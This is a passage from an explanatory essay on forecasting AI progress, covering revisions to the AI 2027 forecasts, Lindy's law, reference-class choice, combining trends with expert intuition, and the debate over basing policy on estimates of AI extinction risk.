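In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates for an automated coder earlier, Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. They moved both dates slightly earlier again in the August update, three months before Kokotajlo forecast that an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027.

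Several newspapers reported in January 2026 that the group had pushed back its prediction from 2027. The dates had moved later, but by less than these reports suggested, because the reports compared two different statistics. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was the year the group considered most likely, not its median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other year less, and the years after 2028 a combined 55%, then 2027 is the most likely year but the median falls after 2028.

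Some of the revisions were clearly responses to data. In 2022 Lifland moved his median ten years earlier after badly underestimating scores on MATH and MMLU. In April 2026 the group used new results for three leading models to shorten its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Other revisions came from the model. In December 2024 Lifland moved his date earlier because an early version gave earlier dates than he had expected. Those dates were partly the result of errors in his own work, and in July 2025 he moved his date later, partly because the model had been corrected.

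Frequent revision isn't a fault in itself. The group's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, so nobody could have predicted the next move by extending the last one. The moves were also small compared with the ranges the group had published. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% range from the simpler model ran from 2025 to 2039, which easily includes the later median of 2031 or 2032. People who planned for the median had to change their plans several times, but would have had little reason to if they had planned for the whole range.

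Revisions would be more informative if each came with a breakdown like the one in December 2025, which separates new data from new assumptions. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI models as thoroughly as others test climate and economic models. For *AI 2027*, a critic did much of that work in their spare time.

### What a detailed story adds

Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable, because the prediction can now fail in one more way. But people often judge the detailed version more likely, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade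 Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the second event can't happen without the first.

A long scenario contains many such details. If it makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. In practice the claims are usually connected, which raises the figure, but many of them are also much less likely than 80%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says he and his co-authors tried to choose the most likely option on the big questions and then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. For instance, he gives perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals in the story.

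The story was therefore almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and its authors never claimed otherwise. But because it is vivid and coherent, it could make readers more confident in the 2027 date than its authors were. A coherent story shows that its events could happen together, which is much weaker than showing that they probably will.

Writing the details down does force forecasters to say what they expect to happen before the final event, so others can check their predictions years earlier. Kokotajlo had already tried this in 2021 with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that he says he based almost entirely on intuition. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the story could pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. Intuition worked impressively well here, but people remember the story because it succeeded, and nobody has counted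 the similar ones that failed.

Sarma and colleagues suggest using AGI forecasts as military planners use scenarios, to prepare for plausible, serious cases without first agreeing on how likely they are. This avoids treating a scenario as a prediction. But planners can't prepare equally for everything, so they still need some idea of which scenarios deserve the most money and attention.

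## How to weigh a trend against intuition

Lifland moved his model's dates by hand because he trusted his own judgement over some of its output. A forecaster with both a trend and an intuition has to decide how much to rely on each. Simple rules often beat experts at predicting technology costs, but that doesn't settle what to do when a particular AI trend looks implausible. People have proposed several general rules for such cases.

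### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, thinks that people who don't know what drives a trend should start from Lindy's law, under which a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In his example, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to erupt again within the hour, but if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, you would have to have arrived at an extraordinarily unusual moment to see it erupt in that time.

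The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose you come across a trend at a random moment in its life. The chance that no more than a tenth of its life has passed is a tenth, the chance that no more than half has passed is a half, and so on. A trend of age t will last at least s more years only if its present age is at most t ÷ (t + s) of its total life. Therefore:

chance of lasting at least s more years = t ÷ (t + s)

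Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, seven years before he wrote. Its chance of lasting at least two more years is 7 ÷ 9, or 78%, which leaves the 22% chance he gives of its ending sooner. But he calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary, and mentions 2017 as an alternative. Other starting points change the answer much more:

| Starting point | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
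|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | 71 years | 3% |
| Rapid growth in training computation, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| Alexander's earlier date, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's main date, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% |

Someone who thinks progress now depends on reasoning models should use the last row, and someone who thinks these models are one more step in a longer process should use an earlier one. Lindy's law doesn't help with that choice.

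The answer also depends on whether "about as long" refers to the median or the average remaining life. The formula sets the median equal to the trend's present age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, instead assumes that the average remaining life is proportional to age. If the average equals the present age t, the chance of lasting s more years is the square of t ÷ (t + s). For Alexander's seven-year trend, this raises the chance of ending within two years from 22% to 40%.

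#### Six old dogs

The physicist Richard Gott popularised the formula in 1993 and applied it to subjects ranging from Stonehenge to the human species. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that its usual derivation fails. The random-moment argument is sound for something whose age you don't know. Once you know the age, you should start from what you already believed about how long such things last and rule out lifetimes shorter than that age. This gives Gott's formula only if your earlier beliefs included no typical lifespan.

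Caves tested Gott's confidence in the rule with dogs. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, six of which were over ten years old. By Gott's formula, each of those six had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each that it would die sooner, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008.

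A rule can also seem successful because its ranges are very wide. In an earlier critique, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age: A Critical Assessment*, Caves notes that when the musical *Cats* had run for 3,885 days, Gott's 95% range for the rest of its run was 100 days to 415 years.

Something's age may not help predict how much longer it will last. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) contrasts power laws, under which the chances of survival improve with age, with memoryless decay, under which they stay the same. If every trend had a 10% chance of ending each year, 19% would end within two years, whatever their age. That is close to Alexander's 22%, but the two assumptions give very different results over longer periods. A seven-year trend would have a 26% chance of lasting another 20 years under Lindy's law and a 12% chance under memoryless decay. We could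 test which assumption fits better by recording how long many past trends lasted. If the logarithm of the number surviving falls in a straight line against age, decay is memoryless. If it falls in a straight line against the logarithm of age, survival follows a power law. Alexander gives no such data for technology.

Alexander prefers to forecast from an understanding of the process, and offers Lindy's law only for people who lack that understanding. AI forecasters know some of the relevant timescales, such as how long data centres take to build. Lindy's law is still a useful reply to someone who treats AI as a black box and expects the trend to end this year. But it is also a bold forecast, because it gives even odds that a seven-year trend will last another seven years. If each doubling takes seven months, that is 12 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 4,000. If each takes four months,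 it is 21 doublings, or a factor of about two million.

### Choosing the past cases

To take the outside view, a forecaster has to decide which past cases are similar. For some questions this is easy. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had finished those one day before the deadline too. Their predictions would have been more accurate if they had relied on that answer instead of their plans.

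The economist Robin Hanson has applied the same method to the whole history of growth. He identifies a series of eras, each growing far faster than the one before:

| Era | What grew | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Brain size | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | Population | 230,000 years |
| Farmers | Population | 860 years |
| Industry | The economy | 58 years at first, now about 15 |

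Hanson extrapolated from these jumps that the next era would have a doubling time of one to two weeks. He also warned that people would make excuses for why the next transition was an exception, as they had for dotcom companies.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky objects that people compare AI with different cases and get different answers. One commenter compared belief in an AI-driven intelligence explosion to religious beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had never come true. If Yudkowsky had to choose, he would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious. He calls this exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the cases that support what it already believed.

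Hanson's table has only three jumps between eras, and the thing that grows changes from brains to people to money. So few cases, and such different ones, are weak evidence that the next jump will be of a similar size. A student's past essays are a better guide to the next one, because the essays are much alike and the same habits produce them all.

Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes, but accepts that for AI this supports only weak, vague predictions. Reasoning about causes also gives forecasters plenty of freedom, since they have to decide which causes matter. Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the argument with a single comparison, and that the inside and outside views both depend on general concepts and differ only in degree. He suggested checking how well forecasters had done when they relied on a concept such as "intelligence" or "self-improvement".

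*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to grade the two men's predictions, concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though weighting the topics differently could make it a tie or a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky himself thinks that history favoured him. So even with the outcomes known, the verdict depends partly on which cases one counts.

A forecaster can limit this freedom by listing several sets of cases before working out what each implies, then publishing all the answers. The choice of set matters little if the answers agree, but if they range from "never" to "doubling every fortnight", past cases barely constrain the forecast. The problem is much smaller when forecasting next year's benchmark score, because earlier yearly gains on the same or similar benchmarks are an obvious comparison.

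### Trends without causes

Some critics say that extending a trend without explaining it isn't empirical. The physicist David Deutsch said in a TED talk that anyone who extends a trend without a good account of its cause is telling you that "a wizard did it". The data are about the past, so applying them to the future needs a justification.

Company revenue shows why forecasters need to know what causes a trend. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion in 2026. Another six years at that pace would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the world economy's present output. But world output has long grown by only 3% to 4% a year, too slowly for any company to reach that size. Both trends are empirical, and they can't both continue. To predict which will end, we have to know something about how companies and economies grow.

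Trend-followers reply that causal explanations are usually incomplete, whereas a trend line already includes the effects of causes that nobody has identified. A sceptic may correctly predict that whatever is driving a trend will run out, but then something else takes over and growth continues. This happened when processor clock speeds stalled but the number of transistors per chip kept rising. The engineer Eric Drexler suggests that people overlook such replacements because an obstacle is concrete and easy to see, while the ways around it are not.

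This explains how extrapolation can work when nobody understands the trend, but not why a new driver should arrive just as the old one fades. Enthusiasm for AI collapsed during the "winters" of 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000. But a chart of computer chess performance over those years has no obvious gap, so a collapse in enthusiasm needn't stop progress on a particular measure.

The reply also relies on examples of trends that survived. Someone who extended Spain's economic growth from 2009 would have done badly over the next decade. World population once grew exponentially, but its growth rate peaked about 60 years ago. We can't know how often a replacement arrives in time without a list of trends drawn up in advance. Farmer and Lafond's list of 53 technologies comes closest, but it leaves out the ones that never improved.

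The lack of an explanation for a trend is a weak reason to reject a forecast for next year, because most of the same causes will probably still apply. It is a much better reason to reject a forecast for 2040, which depends on causes that may not exist yet.

### When to overrule the trend

Paul Meehl used an imaginary professor to show when a decisive fact should override a formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Nobody should stick with the formula here, because the injury is easy to confirm, almost settles the question, and isn't accounted for in the formula. Most reasons for doubting a trend don't meet this standard, and a forecaster who makes an exception in every case has gone back to relying on intuition.

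A known limit can justify overruling a trend if we can work out where the limit is without using the trend itself. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent pace, it would pass the world's present output in a little over four years, so its growth must slow before then. But this limit hardly affects a one-year forecast, since one more year at that pace would bring revenue to about $200 billion, less than 0.2% of world output. Ge and colleagues estimated a ceiling on time horizons, but it was a poor reason to overrule the trend because they had inferred it from the same few data points as the trend.

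Faults in a measure are often easier to confirm. A forecaster who knew that SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests should have overruled any trend line heading for 100%. But some real faults make little difference, such as the statistical mistake that METR corrected in March 2026.

A trend may also depend on an input that is about to run out. AI developers can't multiply their spending on computing power every year forever. That is a reason to expect slower progress, as the AI Futures Project does, but not an immediate halt. Training text seemed to be a similar constraint, but Alexander points out that researchers have kept finding new ways to generate data. Developers also lengthened time horizons during years when OpenAI's models barely improved at predicting text.

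Finally, the process behind a trend may change. In early 2025, a forecaster could have known that developers had begun training models to reason at length. This was a good reason to distrust METR's seven-month doubling time, which soon proved too slow. But a forecaster can also overestimate the effect of such a change. The fastest doubling time METR reported in January 2026 seems to have been too fast for GPT-6 Astra.

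Forecasters often aren't sure whether a fact justifies overruling a trend. Suppose a trend points to three doublings, but there is a 30% chance that a chip shortage will stop growth. The average is 2.1 doublings, but neither outcome is close to that. A forecast that gives a 70% chance of about three doublings and a 30% chance of none is more informative. Forecasters who record each fact they used to overrule a trend, and the effect they expected it to have, can later check whether their exceptions made their forecasts more accurate than the trend.

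### Averaging by past accuracy

When no decisive fact is available, a forecaster can combine the trend and the intuition, giving more weight to whichever has been more accurate. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight for each is one divided by the square of its typical error:

combined forecast = (w₁ × trend + w₂ × intuition) ÷ (w₁ + w₂), where w = 1 ÷ (typical error)²

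Suppose a trend predicts three doublings of some quantity, with a typical error of one doubling, and an expert's intuition is that there will be one doubling, with a typical error of two. The weights are 1 and 1/4:

(1 × 3 + 0.25 × 1) ÷ 1.25 = 2.6 doublings

The combined forecast is about a sixfold rise, compared with eightfold from the trend and twofold from the intuition. Its typical error is about 0.9 doublings, slightly less than the trend's. An intuition half as accurate as the trend therefore deserves some weight, but it improves the forecast only a little.

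The benefit of combining the two forecasts disappears if their errors are too strongly correlated. In this example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the best weight for the intuition to zero. Some correlation is likely, because experts have usually seen the chart before they consult their intuition, and a sudden breakthrough can make both forecasts wrong. An expert's opinion is more independent if the forecaster asks for it before showing them the trend.

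When the track record is short, the weights are mostly guesswork. Suppose the typical errors, one doubling for the trend and two for the intuition, each come from only four past forecasts. If errors follow a bell curve, the 95% range runs from the trend being about six times as accurate as the intuition to its being somewhat less accurate. Across that range, the best combined forecast varies from a threefold to nearly an eightfold rise. Equal weights would give two doublings, or a fourfold rise, and at least nobody can adjust them to get a preferred answer.

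The formula also assumes that neither forecast is consistently too high or too low. If an expert's past forecasts were all too low by one doubling, it makes sense to correct the new one before averaging, though a bias estimated from a few cases may not last.

If the two methods' errors are independent and typically one and two doublings, their forecasts should usually differ by about 2.2 doublings, so a gap of two is unremarkable. A gap of eight would almost certainly mean that at least one method is less accurate than its record suggests. The forecaster would then do better to find out which assumption had failed than to average the forecasts, which would hide the problem.

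### Forecasts without a trend

None of these methods helps much in estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. There is no trend to extend, and no forecaster can have a record of accuracy on the question. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such probabilities. They think the comparisons people have made to the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

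Part of their argument is about legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, unlike a person betting on a horse, who doesn't have to explain the odds. Those reasons shouldn't rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden particular companies and users because of a speculative risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about what happens when officials put these extinction probabilities into a cost-benefit calculation. If eight billion lives are at stake, a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. The first could justify drastic measures that the second would not. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Someone who also counts all the people who might ever live will put preventing extinction above every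 other priority, however small its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

They think forecasts of AI capabilities and economic effects can help with lower-stakes policy, because outcomes will show who forecasts well. On existential risk, they want governments to choose policies that make sense under a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they believe are unnecessary and probably increase the risk.

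One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that governments should also want policies that work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. But people who build dangerous technology can impose risks on others without their consent, so the appeal to legitimacy doesn't clearly favour developers.

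A related reply is that people who avoid giving numbers still make estimates. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself an optimist because she put the chance of catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a figure of around 0.015%. They too are judging how large the risk would have to be to matter, though they could reasonably say that this isn't a forecast.

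Numbers make changes of opinion easier to follow. In the winter of 2021–22, commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, and one headline two weeks before the invasion said it wouldn't. Over the same period, the probability on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars but much weaker support for forecasts of extinction, because forecasters could learn from earlier wars and the question had an answer within weeks. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

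A better defence of rough probabilities is that a decision may not need a precise one. A policy is worth its cost if:

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk the policy removes × harm avoided > cost

Suppose a safety requirement would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe and cost 0.02% as much as the catastrophe would. The requirement is worthwhile if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.2%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the experts' 3% both exceed that, so the two groups could agree on the requirement despite their disagreement about the risk. If it cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 2% and the choice would depend on which group was right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would then apply fully. The share of the risk that the requirement removes is also a guess, and an error in it matters just as much.

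Another reader of their essay pointed out that a single probability of catastrophe doesn't make clear what people are assumed to be doing about it. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody intervenes, then estimate how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such natural baseline, because customers want controllable systems and companies already try to build them. A forecaster who says 5% may be assuming strict regulation or none. Governments would learn more from two estimates, one with a proposed policy and one without it. Both could be badly wrong, but they would show how much difference the forecaster expects the policy to make.
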